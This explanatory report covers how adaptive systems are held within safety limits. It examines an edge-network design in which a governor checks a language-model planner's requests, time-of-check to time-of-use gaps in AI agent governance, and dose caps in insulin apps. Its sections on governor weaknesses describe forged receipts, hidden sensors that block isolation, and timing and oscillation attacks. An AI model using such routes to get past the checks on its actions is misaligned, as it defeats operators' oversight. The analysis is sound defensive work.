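Hospitals do produce this many alarms. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, counted 41,735 low-oxygen alarms in 16,212 hours of monitoring 49 newborns in Nairobi. At that rate, 92,800 alarms would take about 36,000 hours of monitoring, or two and a half months with 20 babies monitored continuously.

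Getting enough successes may be harder. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days in an Australian intensive care unit, where staff acted on only 5% of them. The simulated ward had an assumed success rate of 99% for routine alarms. A rule that required an intervention after 90% of all alarms would fail in the Australian unit, so its designers would have to restrict the trigger to alarms that deserve a response.

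Comparing many possible settings on one set of data makes it even harder to certify any of them. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) studied a program that silences false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, using 5,037 real alarms from three US hospitals, 71% of them false. Certification required 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. When the program compared 885 settings, each had to meet a much stricter standard to allow for lucky results, and only 1 of 15 runs could certify any of them on separate data. When the program first used other data to choose a smaller set of settings, 8 of 15 runs succeeded. The governor avoids this stricter standard by testing a single revision.

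### Who decides which cases are critical

The joint test protects only the group that the designers named. If they leave the protected trigger empty, the governor skips the critical test. If they define it too narrowly, a revision can fail patients just outside the definition. Adding requirements to the protected response also has a drawback, because no later revision can relax them. The researchers advise designers to base the trigger on the safety requirement and not to widen it just to collect evidence faster.

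Syed and Yasaei's data show how easily an average can hide errors in a small group. About 6% of the alarms had no usable pulse signal. Among silenced alarms in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The group exceeded the 5% limit in two of three training runs, although the overall figure met it every time. The guarantee still held because it applied only to the average. The researchers judged the group too small to certify separately. The program could simply leave those alarms on, but someone has to make that decision.

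Failures of this kind also occur in long-term prediction. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines forecasts of Alzheimer's disease progression, given as ranges that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases. The ranges met that share overall but fell short for the highest-risk patients in 57 of 68 comparisons. Calculating ranges separately for each group did not reliably solve the problem. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so for only 58% of patients with two copies of a variant of the APOE gene. The governor's separate test instead handles scarce data by keeping the old rule until enough critical cases have accumulated.

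Designers can also look for groups they failed to name. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test of whether a model performs adequately on every subgroup above a chosen size. An auditor can check the result repeatedly while collecting cases, and the test can show that the model performs inadequately on some group without identifying the worst one. The test does not cover a critical group smaller than the chosen size.

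### After the revision takes effect

The governor's evidence comes from alarms that sounded before the revision took effect. It applies to later alarms only if conditions stay the same, which no amount of earlier data can prove. Two wards could have identical records up to the day of the change and then diverge because one loses its night staff. Even the test sample can mix old and new conditions, so a revision might pass largely on results from before a decline. No revision passed this way under the joint test in the 100 simulated histories, but the lifetime bound does not rule it out.

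The governor's detector could easily miss such a decline, because it tracks only the overall success rate. If 1% of alarms are critical and all the critical ones begin to fail, the overall rate drops by at most one percentage point. Even if the detector registers the drop, it only permits a new proposal and does not restore the earlier rule. A monitor like the one Cao and colleagues built for learned safety certificates could track the critical alarms separately, but it could signal a problem only after some of them had failed.

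## Hospital edge networks: an AI planner that may only submit typed requests

A hospital's oxygen alarms may reach nurses over the same wireless network that carries routine readings from other devices. If an attacker takes over one of those devices and floods the network, security software can slow the device's traffic or disconnect it. But if the software makes a mistake, it could slow the alarms instead.

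In *Autonomy in Check*, Ahmad and colleagues divide this job between several programs on a small computer at the edge of the network, close to the devices. The adaptive component is a *planner*, which reads the state of the network and requests security measures. It can be a set of rules, a learned policy or a language model. A *governor* accepts or rejects each request. A *compiler* carries out the accepted ones by changing entries in tables inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Small programs in the kernel read these tables as packets arrive and apply the limits in them. Engineers install these programs beforehand using eBPF.

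The protected bounds are the governor's settings: which traffic is protected, how much bandwidth to keep free for it, and the minimum time between changes. Most of the separation is by integration, because the planner has no access to the tables or the compiler.

### Six types of request

The planner can submit only six types of request. Each has a fixed impact score:

| Request | Effect | Impact |
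|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches some traffic without affecting it | 0 |
| Request approval | Asks a human operator to decide | 0 |
| Roll back | Returns to the last stable state that the governor approved | 1 |
| Limit rate | Slows some traffic, with protected traffic exempt | 2 |
| Escalate | Has a more powerful computer inspect some traffic | 3 |
| Isolate | Cuts off non-critical traffic or devices | 4 |

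The planner fills in details such as the device and the duration. It cannot submit free text, a kernel command or a new filtering program.

Designers of radio networks use similarly narrow vocabularies. In *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), a language model turns an operator's goals into policies that contain only values, and fixed programs control the radio. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) describes a validator that removes unsupported operations and forces numbers into their permitted range. If the result is still invalid, the validator loads a default configuration. Ahmad and colleagues' governor instead rejects a bad request, reports the failed check to the planner and sometimes suggests a milder measure.

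### The governor's five checks

Suppose the planner asks to slow device 3 for 60 seconds. Write *a* for the request and *t* for the current time, counted in steps of 100 ms. The governor accepts the request only if it passes all five checks:

1. *Validity*: *a* ∈ *A*, where *A* is the set of well-formed requests. The request must be one of the six types, and its details must have the right types and lie within range.
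2. *Flow safety*: scope(*a*) ∩ *F* = ∅, where *F* is the protected traffic. A restrictive measure must not touch protected traffic. Requests for approval and rollbacks are exempt.
3. *Headroom*: headroom(*a*) ≥ *r*. The measure must leave at least *r* of bandwidth free for protected services.
4. *Stability*: *t* − *t*_last ≥ Δ. At least Δ steps must have passed since the governor last approved a measure for the same traffic.
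5. *Proportionality*: impact(*a*) ≤ max(1, 4*s* · *c*(*u*)). The impact must suit the severity *s* of the threat and the uncertainty *u* of the measurements. The factor *c*(*u*) is 1 while *u* is at most 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at *u* = 1.

With a severity of 0.6 and low uncertainty, the last formula gives a ceiling of 2.4. The governor could then slow device 3 but not isolate it. If the uncertainty rose to 0.8, the ceiling would drop to 1, leaving only monitoring, human approval and rollback.

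### From approval to the kernel's tables

When the governor accepts a request, it issues a signed receipt:

*ρ* = ⟨*t*, *a*, *H*(*x*), HMACₖ(*t* | *a* | *H*(*x*))⟩.

*H*(*x*) is a hash, a short fingerprint of the network state *x* that the governor used. The last part is a code calculated from the other three parts and a secret key *k*. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid code for a different request. The compiler checks the code, selects a preset rate for device 3, writes it into the table and adds the receipt to a log.

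Different mechanisms protect each step:

| Step | What holds the planner back | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The planner submits a request | The governor accepts only six types with valid details | Types, checked at run time |
| The governor judges it | The checks run in a separate process | Process separation |
| The compiler accepts it | The receipt needs a valid code | Cryptography |
| The compiler writes the entry | Only the compiler has access to the tables | Process permissions |
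| The kernel applies the entry | The planner cannot load programs, and entries must fit a fixed format | Permissions and types |

Ahmad and colleagues state that only the governor holds the cryptographic key, but checking this kind of code requires the same key. If the compiler has a copy, an attacker who takes over the compiler can forge receipts. Such an attacker could change the tables anyway, but forged receipts would also make the log useless as evidence. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires public-key signatures for its receipts, which anyone can check without the key used to create them.

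The trusted computing base includes the governor, the compiler, the eBPF programs, the kernel and the hardware. The fixed eBPF programs limit what a compromised compiler can do, but it could still set a very low rate for an alarm device, because that is a valid table entry. The base also includes the *state builder*, a program that assembles the network state from measurements every 100 ms. The governor gets the network state from the same state builder as the planner, although Ahmad and colleagues describe it as judging requests against the actual state of the system. False measurements can therefore mislead both the governor and the planner, as in the mobile radio network.

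### A language model as the planner

The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, connected to a 5G test network at the University of Oulu. Three microcontrollers simulated medical sensors and connected to the Pi over Wi-Fi. Each sent a 20-byte alarm message every 100 ms and a larger routine message every second. The test involved no patients or hospital equipment.

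The researchers tried a rule-based planner and a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that ran on a separate machine. In a 30-minute run without an attack, the language model made 473 decisions, or about one every four seconds. Most of them (422) contained no usable request, only prose or text that resembled one. The governor accepted 13 of the other 51 and rejected 38:

- 19 were malformed, such as a rate limit of zero.
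- 5 would have restricted protected traffic.
- 14 were out of proportion to the threat, such as escalating all traffic.

Developers can prevent most malformed requests by restricting a model's output to a fixed format as it writes. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested this on five small models. The restriction raised the share of outputs with a valid format to 100% for every model, from between 79% and 100% depending on the model. However, one model that should have searched the web and then sent an email only ever requested the search, which the format allowed. Another made both requests, but its email contained only the numbers 1 to 5.

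A fixed format can hide errors. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), forcing small models to use one raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. But correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and well-formed wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no change in accuracy for two models whose requests were already well formed.

A request's type doesn't show whether the request is right, because that depends on what is happening in the network. "Slow device 3 for 60 seconds" has the same type whether device 3 is flooding the network or sending an alarm. The governor's other four checks bring in some of this context, and they rejected 19 of the language model's 32 well-formed requests, but they cannot catch every mistake. If device 2 is the attacker and device 3 is sending harmless routine data, a request to slow device 3 may pass all five checks.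 One such error can also affect later steps. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted one wrong but valid detail into an AI agent's first request. In runs where every request passed validation, the share of tasks that ended in error rose from 26% to 71%.

The governor also cannot make the planner act. A planner that only monitors during a real attack passes every proportionality check, because monitoring has an impact of 0.

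### Alarm traffic with and without the governor

The governor was fast. Its 99th-percentile decision time ranged from 76 to 129 microseconds, which is negligible next to the language model's four seconds. But the runs without an attack do not show that it protected the alarms. Each of the four set-ups produced about 54,000 intervals between alarm messages, which should have been 100 ms long:

| Set-up | Excess over 100 ms, 99th percentile | Excess, 99.9th percentile | Intervals over 150 ms |
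|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 5.8 ms | 18.3 ms | 3 |
| Rules with governor | 7.3 ms | 40.4 ms | 18 |
| Rules without governor | 7.0 ms | 41.0 ms | 23 |
| Language model with governor | 6.5 ms | 33.8 ms | 19 |

No messages went missing in any run. The alarms were about as regular without the governor as with it, and most regular when nothing adapted. With so few long intervals, the difference between 18 and 23 could easily be chance. The governor did no visible harm in these runs. The researchers did not run the language model without the governor, which would have been a better test of the governor's value because that planner tried to restrict protected traffic five times. They also do not report how regular the alarms were during the attacks.

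Regular intervals do not prove prompt delivery either. If every alarm arrived two seconds late, the intervals would still be 100 ms. The researchers planned to measure the delay but dropped this because the devices' clocks drifted apart, and some messages appeared to arrive before the sensors had sent them.

The traffic was too light to trigger the headroom check in any run. Ahmad and colleagues set the reserve at 6.4 kbit/s and describe it as twice the normal alarm traffic. But by the message sizes they report, the three devices' alarms use 4.8 kbit/s without packet headers and more than 6.4 kbit/s with them. The deployment was also too small to show how several governors would coordinate. If two governors kept separate records of recent changes, each could approve changes to the same traffic without accounting for those the other had approved.

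### Oscillation and hidden sensors

An attacker can misuse an adaptive system without causing a single large mistake. *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources* (Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta) describes attacks that use a small, inconspicuous amount of traffic to keep a system adjusting, so that it wastes much of its capacity. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (2021) covers a version that affects cloud services, called the YoYo attack. Periodic bursts of traffic make the service alternate between adding and removing machines, and the customer has to pay for the added machines.

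The governor's stability check is meant to limit such oscillation. The prototype required 500 ms between changes to the same traffic, so it permitted at most two changes per second. The researchers sent 300 requests directly to the governor at twice that rate, and the check rejected 149 of them (49.7%). This was expected, because every other request arrived too early. The protection comes from the limit of two changes per second, whatever the rejection rate. An attacker sending requests at ten times the permitted rate would have about 90% rejected but still get two changes per second.

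The ceiling can also hinder the defender. As the formula is written, any approved measure, even monitoring, restarts the waiting time. An attacker who can reach the governor could keep submitting harmless requests about a compromised device, and the governor would reject most of the planner's attempts to isolate it.

Across all the attack runs, the governor accepted 86.9% of requests with the rule-based planner and 48.0% with the language model. These rates are weak evidence of which planner was safer, because the 300 injected requests made up a quarter of the 1,223 requests with the rule-based planner but 87% of the 344 with the language model. The first total was larger because the rule-based planner made about one request per second.

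In another attack, the researchers hid the reports of two of the three sensors from the state builder. They classed the attack as contained because the system had registered the manipulation: the measured uncertainty rose to 0.6. But if severity runs from 0 to 1, the proportionality ceiling at that uncertainty is at most 3.2, so the governor would reject any request for isolation. An attacker could therefore avoid being cut off by hiding some sensors' reports. The planner could still ask a human or, if the severity were high enough, limit the attacker's traffic.

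### The window after approval

A new rule reaches the kernel and takes full effect after a short delay. The researchers sent bursts of traffic during this window, just after the governor had approved a change, to measure how much would get through. The window lasted 2.6 ms on average and let through about 1,280 bytes. They class this attack as only partly contained. If an attacker could also force two changes per second, the windows would total about 5 ms in each second and let through about 2.6 kB.

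The 2.6 ms is measured from approval, so it excludes the time needed to notice an attack. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), which covers similar defences, notes that its measured delay from detection to enforcement does not mean the system blocks the first malicious packet. With the language model as planner, an attack could continue for several seconds before the governor received any request.

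The delay can also make the governor's checks out of date. Suppose a measure would leave 8 kbit/s free for alarms, above the reserve of 6.4 kbit/s. The governor approves it, but before the compiler writes the entry, other traffic takes up 3 kbit/s. The receipt is genuine, so the compiler goes ahead, leaving only 5 kbit/s for alarms. The hash in the receipt identifies the state that the governor checked, but cannot show that this state still holds. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) notes that a cryptographic fingerprint alone cannot solve this problem.

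### When the check and the act are separate steps

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) generalises the problem to systems that govern AI agents.

Write Adm(*s*, *a*) for the statement that action *a* is permissible in state *s*. In a *split* system, deciding and acting are separate steps, and an outside event *e* can occur between them:

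*s* → decide on *a* → *e* changes *s* to *s*\* → carry out *a* in *s*\*.

If Adm(*s*, *a*) is true but Adm(*s*\*, *a*) is false, the system carries out a forbidden action even though its decision was correct. An *atomic* system decides and acts in one indivisible step, so *e* cannot occur in between. Fernandez's theorem assumes that outside events can occur at any moment, that the system cannot delay them, and that one of them can make a permitted action forbidden. Under these assumptions, every split system can carry out a forbidden action, but an atomic system cannot.

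The check and the action need a lock that keeps other programs from changing the relevant data until the action is complete, or a database transaction that covers both. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) likewise requires the check and the write to form one atomic step when an AI system's permissions may have changed. A second check just before acting only shortens the gap in which the data can change. Better rules do not help, because the decision was already right for the state it was based on.

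Under the theorem, a system with a gap between decision and action is unsafe until someone closes the gap. This is nearly true by definition, because Fernandez counts locks and transactions as ways of building an atomic system. The theorem is still useful for identifying which designs have a gap. Fernandez classes widely used tools such as Open Policy Agent as split systems, because they return a decision and leave another program to act on it. By the same test, the hospital governor is a split system unless something prevents changes until the compiler has finished.

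The printed assumptions also need a small correction. One requires that some action is permissible in some state, and another that an event can lead to a state where some action is impermissible. The proof needs both to refer to the same action and the same starting state. Otherwise, a system that permits only monitoring, which no event can make impermissible, meets both assumptions but never carries out an impermissible action.

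The theorem covers the worst case. A split system is safe if nothing else can change the state, and it may be safe enough if changes are rare. Fernandez accepts that split systems have valid uses. Atomicity is also limited to things the system controls. A lock can protect a table from other programs, but it cannot stop a device from sending more traffic. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes an atomic admission step for AI agents and limits its guarantee to the moment of admission. A permission can still change before an outside service carries out the action, so the service may need to make its own check.

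Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol has the same difficulty. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* classes it as atomic because it issues and uses up a single-use token in one ledger operation. However, *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) lists the token, the ledger record and the change to the system as successive steps. A single-use token prevents an agent from using one approval twice, but conditions can still change before the approved change happens, especially if it happens in another organisation's system.

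Human approval makes the gap much longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. If two one-credit requests are checked against that total, both pass, and spending reaches 11. The same can happen if one request waits for a manager while the other goes through. Fernandez shows that the system has to recheck the waiting request when the manager approves it, and carry it out in the same step. This would apply to the hospital planner's requests for approval, though none occurred in the attack tests.

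When a check and the action that depends on it can't be made a single atomic step, designers can at least shorten the gap between them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied AI agents that operate web browsers. A page can change during the roughly ten seconds an agent spends planning a click, so the agent might press "Subscribe" where "Continue" used to be. All ten agents they tested were vulnerable to at least one kind of change. The researchers added a check for changes just before each click, which cut the gap to about 0.13 s. This blocked the attack in all 14 test cases, whereas a warning in the agent's instructions made no difference.

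The operating system can sometimes remove the gap. *ProcRoute* (Sagayam, 2026) describes a system that controls which programs on a laptop may reach a company's internal network. The kernel checks permission during the call that opens a connection, before it sends any packet. Updates to the rules can still create a gap. When Sagayam repeatedly cleared and reloaded the rules of an ordinary Linux firewall, 3,085 of 3,485 forbidden connection attempts succeeded. ProcRoute instead changes individual entries in a safe order: it removes old permissions before adding new ones, and adds newly protected addresses before removing old ones. None of 1.24 million forbidden attempts succeeded during its updates.

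That ordering prevents an update from briefly allowing something that both the old and new rules forbid. It would not close the hospital system's 2.6 ms window, because the old rule, which allows the traffic, still applies during that time. ProcRoute has a similar problem with connections that are already open. When an administrator withdraws a permission, the program cannot open new connections, but an existing one can stay open for up to a second, until the next sweep.

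## Insulin dosing apps: a self-adjusting sensitivity estimate under hard-coded dose caps

The hospital planner ran on a test network with simulated sensors, but people with type 1 diabetes have relied on adaptive dosing software in daily life for about a decade. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose it themselves. Too little leaves glucose high, and too much can push it low enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness.

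An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the pump. Patients and their relatives built such systems before any company sold one, and published the code. OpenAPS, released in 2015, is both a system and an algorithm. AAPS runs that algorithm on Android phones, and Loop is an iPhone app with its own algorithm. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 3,262 people had said they used an open-source system by March 2024, and that the true number is probably higher.

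In insulin dosing apps, the adaptive component is an estimate of how strongly the patient responds to insulin, and the safety limits are hard-coded caps on the dose.

### From a glucose reading to a dose

A pump delivers insulin slowly and continuously at a *basal rate* that follows a daily schedule, and in single larger doses called *boluses*, usually for meals. A program can also order a *temporary basal rate*, which replaces the scheduled one for a set time.

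A new sensor reading arrives every 5 minutes. In its basic form, the algorithm that OpenAPS describes then predicts where glucose will end up:

eventual glucose = current glucose − sensitivity × active insulin.

*Sensitivity* is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. *Active insulin* is insulin already delivered that has yet to take effect.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and one unit is still active. The algorithm predicts that glucose will fall to 170. To reach a target of 100, the patient needs another 70 / 50 = 1.4 units. Delivering that within 30 minutes takes 2.8 U/h (units per hour) on top of, say, a scheduled rate of 0.6 U/h, so the algorithm calculates a total rate of 3.4 U/h.

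If the phone loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its schedule. The schedule is the backup controller and works without the app, but it is a limited backup because it cannot respond if glucose is already falling.

### The estimate that adapts

A patient's insulin sensitivity changes with exercise, illness and other factors. OpenAPS's *Auto-sensitivity mode (Autosens)* describes a feature that tracks these changes. Autosens compares each change in glucose with the change that the active insulin should have caused. If glucose should have fallen by 5 mg/dL in five minutes but fell by 8, Autosens counts the reading as a sign of extra sensitivity. It excludes readings taken while the body is absorbing a meal. It calculates sensitivity over the last 8 hours and over the last 24, and uses the more cautious result.

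The output is a ratio. The algorithm multiplies the basal rate by this ratio and divides the insulin sensitivity setting by it. If the ratio is 1, the patient's settings look right. If it is below 1, the patient seems more sensitive to insulin than usual, so the algorithm gives less.

By default, the ratio must stay between 0.7 and 1.2. This admissible envelope is deliberately asymmetric, so a run of odd readings can cut the basal rate by up to 30% but raise it by at most 20%. Users can widen the range, but OpenAPS advises against it. The calculation doesn't use machine learning and is simple enough for a patient to check against the log.

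### Caps between the algorithm and the patient

The algorithm may not order every rate it calculates. OpenAPS caps temporary basal rates at the lowest of three numbers:

- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump;
- 3 times the highest rate in the daily schedule;
- 4 times the rate scheduled for the current hour.

If the pump's maximum is 4 U/h, the highest scheduled rate is 1.0 U/h and the current scheduled rate is 0.6 U/h, the cap is 2.4 U/h. That is four times the current rate, which is lower than both the pump's maximum and three times the highest scheduled rate (3.0 U/h). The cap reduces the request from 3.4 U/h to 2.4 U/h. Over half an hour, the patient would receive 0.9 units more than scheduled instead of 1.4, and the algorithm recalculates long before the half hour is over.

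The cap also limits the damage from a bad sensitivity estimate. With the same glucose reading and target, the two ends of the Autosens range give these results:

| Autosens ratio | Sensitivity used | Basal rate used | Rate requested | Rate after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71 mg/dL per unit | 0.42 U/h | 1.8 U/h | 1.8 U/h |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 42 | 0.72 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

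A moderate rate can run for hours, so a cap on the rate does not limit the total. A second kind of cap limits active insulin. In the original OpenAPS design, the algorithm could raise active insulin only a chosen amount above what came from the patient's own boluses. That amount was zero by default, so a new system could withhold insulin and later replace what it had withheld, but could not add more than that.

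The documentation for AAPS adds hard limits, which depend on the type of patient selected in the settings. The full sequence, from the algorithm outwards, is:

| Limit | Where it applies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ratio, 0.7 to 1.2 | In the algorithm | The user, in advanced settings |
| 3 times highest rate, 4 times current rate | In the algorithm | The user, in advanced settings |
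| Maximum basal rate and active insulin | In the app's settings | The user, up to the hard limit |
| Hard limits by patient type | In the app's code | The user, by selecting another type or by editing the code and rebuilding the app |
| Maximum temporary basal rate | In the pump | Whoever configures the pump |

Only the last of these limits, the pump's maximum rate, is separate from the app. The pump ignores commands for a higher rate, so this limit still holds if a bug disables all the others.

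The hard limit on the basal rate is 2 U/h for a child, 5 for a teenager and 10 for an adult. A child with the settings in the example would therefore get at most 2 U/h instead of 2.4. For the adult, the hard limit is too high to affect the rate.

Another OpenAPS feature, Autotune, can change some of the caps. It gradually adjusts the patient's settings, including the scheduled rates, using weeks of data. The multipliers stay at 3 and 4, but they now apply to rates that Autotune has adjusted. If Autotune raised the current rate from 0.6 to 0.7, the cap of 4 times that rate would rise from 2.4 to 2.8. The pump's maximum and the hard limits would not change.

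### Why the first algorithm could not give a bolus

OpenAPS's developers began with an untested program that might contain serious bugs. One bug they considered was sending the same command repeatedly. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often one can follow another, so a program that repeated a 1-unit bolus ten times would deliver 10 units. Sending ten commands to set the rate to 2.4 U/h leaves the rate at 2.4 U/h and only makes it last slightly longer. The first algorithm, oref0, therefore had no command for giving a bolus.

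The developers also wanted any overdose to be slow enough for the patient to correct by eating sugar. In the example, half an hour at the cap adds 0.9 units, which 9 g of sugar would offset for someone who needs one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate. This makes the patient part of the trusted computing base, because the safeguard works only if they notice their glucose falling and can eat. The safeguard is weakest at night, when patients also benefit most from automation.

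### What changed with small automatic boluses

Insulin under the skin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so a raised basal rate is a slow answer to a meal. A later algorithm, oref1, can give small boluses of its own, called *supermicroboluses*. Its developers had to replace the protection they were giving up, and did so with a series of checks:

1. The program reads the pump's full history and the amount of insulin left in its reservoir.
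2. It calculates the dose, and how long the basal rate would have to stay at zero for glucose to recover if the patient absorbed no more food.
3. It sets the basal rate to zero for that long and confirms that the pump has obeyed.
4. It checks the reservoir again, confirms that no other bolus is under way, and gives the dose.

The zero rate comes first so that a lost connection leaves the patient with too little insulin rather than too much. The reservoir is checked a second time because another device might have dosed the patient since the first check, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem from the hospital network. A short gap remains between the second check and the dose, so OpenAPS limits each microbolus to a third of the insulin required. If two devices dose at the same moment, the patient gets two thirds. AAPS allows half, so two simultaneous doses would deliver the whole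 requirement.

AAPS also limits each microbolus to 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin and to whatever remains of the active-insulin allowance. It calculates the first limit from the basal rate as adjusted by Autosens. At a basal rate of 0.6 U/h, that limit is 0.3 units, and an Autosens ratio of 1.2 raises it to 0.36. The adaptive component can therefore raise one of its own limits, but by no more than 20% unless someone widens the range of allowed ratios.

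The larger change is in how fast insulin can be delivered. A microbolus of 0.3 units every 5 minutes comes to 3.6 U/h, six times the scheduled rate, if glucose keeps rising enough to warrant it. The old cap of 2.4 U/h doesn't prevent this because it applies only to basal rates. Users can also raise the microbolus limit above 30 minutes of basal insulin. At 90 minutes, the most that AAPS recommends, the maximum delivery rate is 18 times the scheduled rate.

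The cap on active insulin now has to do most of the work, and AAPS sets its hard limit higher when microboluses are on:

| Hard limit on active insulin, in units | Child | Teenager | Adult | Insulin-resistant adult | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without automatic boluses | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| With automatic boluses | 7 | 13 | 22 | 30 | 70 |

The limit in the first row counts only basal insulin, while the limit in the second also counts boluses. AAPS's *Release notes* for version 2.0 announced this change in 2018. If an adult has 6 units still active from a meal bolus, the algorithm could bring total active insulin to 13 units under the old hard limit and can bring it to 22 under the new one. The new limit is stricter only for someone with more than 15 units active from boluses.

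Neither figure is a safe dose. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 7 units without food would be enough to lower it by 350 mg/dL. The hard limits have to suit every adult, including those who need far more insulin, so they mostly block absurd settings. Each patient is protected by the lower limit they enter themselves. AAPS suggests starting with an average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate, which is 8 units for someone who takes 5 units with a meal and has a highest basal rate of 1.0 unit per hour.

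All of these limits depend on the sensor. If it reads 220 when the true value is 90, the algorithm doses for 220 until it reaches a cap. AAPS therefore restricts some microbolus settings to sensors it classifies as reliable, and stops automatic corrections for high glucose if it detects duplicate readings.

### Caps that users can edit

By default, Loop gives 40% of the recommended bolus at each step. Its source code declares this figure with `static let`, and in Swift, the app's language, running code cannot reassign a value declared with `let`. This type-level enforcement prevents the algorithm from changing the figure, but a person can still change 0.4 to 0.5 in the source code and rebuild the app.

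LoopKit's *Custom Edits* explains how to change safety limits and checks in Loop's code, with the file and line number for each edit. Since version 3.2.0, Loop has stopped automatic dosing when active insulin reaches twice the user's maximum bolus, and the page shows how to raise that cap to three times. The cap does not apply to boluses that the user orders by hand. Another edit removes the face, fingerprint or passcode check before a bolus by adding `false` to one condition. LoopKit warns that this check is an important safety feature and that users are responsible for their edits.

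Some patients have good reasons to move a cap. Large boluses can leak out along the tube under the skin, so a patient might limit each one to 5 units and still need 15 active units for a meal, but the standard cap would stop automatic dosing at 10. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, argue more broadly that the one-size-fits-all design of commercial systems leaves many people short of their glucose targets. They report that users who adjusted their own settings were the first to manage without announcing meals to the system, and that no commercial product had clearance for that use by January 2026. Another argument is autonomy. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, point out that people with type 1 diabetes make treatment decisions several times a day whatever technology they use.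 A locked cap in an app gives little protection to someone who is allowed to inject 10 units by hand.

The objections are practical. Lal and colleagues acknowledge that the OpenAPS algorithm has more adjustable settings than any other, that few specialists have the expertise to tune them, and that users depend on volunteers for support. An edit can also fail unexpectedly. For example, LoopKit warns against letting users set their insulin needs to 0%, because Loop would then divide by zero and show no valid prediction until six hours after the setting ends. The argument from autonomy is also weaker for a child, whose parents choose the settings.

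The developers have kept some control. AAPS requires new users to complete a series of objectives before it unlocks automatic dosing and then microboluses. If a user ignores an update past its expiry date, AAPS goes back to only suggesting doses. Since the code is public, a determined user could presumably remove these restrictions as well.

### Evidence from trials and clinics

The main measure in this research is *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest randomised trial. In it, 73 adults used an open-source system for 12 weeks, then half of them stopped announcing meals to it for another 12. Time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage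 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Both groups used the same system, so the trial does not compare it with anything else.

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 97 children and adults to a modified version of AAPS or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, the share of time that glucose was in the target range had risen from 61% to 71% with AAPS and fallen from 58% to 55% without it. No one in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Dana Lewis, the second author, is affiliated with OpenAPS.

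Observational studies cover more people. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, but the study had no control group. Hejla and colleagues examined up to 18 months of records from 143 young people in British Columbia on open-source systems and 55 on a commercial one, the Tandem t:slim. Time in range did not differ significantly between the groups. One person in each group had severe low glucose, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

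That last study probably makes both kinds of system look somewhat safer than they are. It included only people who had used their system for at least six months, so it excluded anyone who had a bad start and gave up. By 18 months, only 30 of the 143 open-source users still supplied sensor data. A clinic had also built and supported the open-source users' systems, so their results may not apply to parents who edit the code at home.

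The trials show that whole systems work well for the participants, but they provide little evidence about the caps. In the trial by Burnside and colleagues, 44 people used AAPS for 24 weeks, or about 20 years of use in total. No severe lows occurred, but the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 years of use, at 95% confidence. A bug that repeats a command might be far rarer than that. If no such fault occurred during a trial, the results would have been the same with the caps removed. Patients also eat when they feel their glucose falling, which can hide a dosing error. To test the caps directly, engineers would have to send the software false readings and repeated commands and measure how much insulin the pump delivers. A trial of a standard or locked version provides no evidence about a copy in which someone has changed 2.0 to 3.0.

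### The version of Loop that the FDA cleared

Tidepool, a non-profit, took Loop through the US approval process. According to Tidepool, data from the observational study of Loop users was a central part of its submission. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 as a prescription product for people aged six and over (FDA, 2023).

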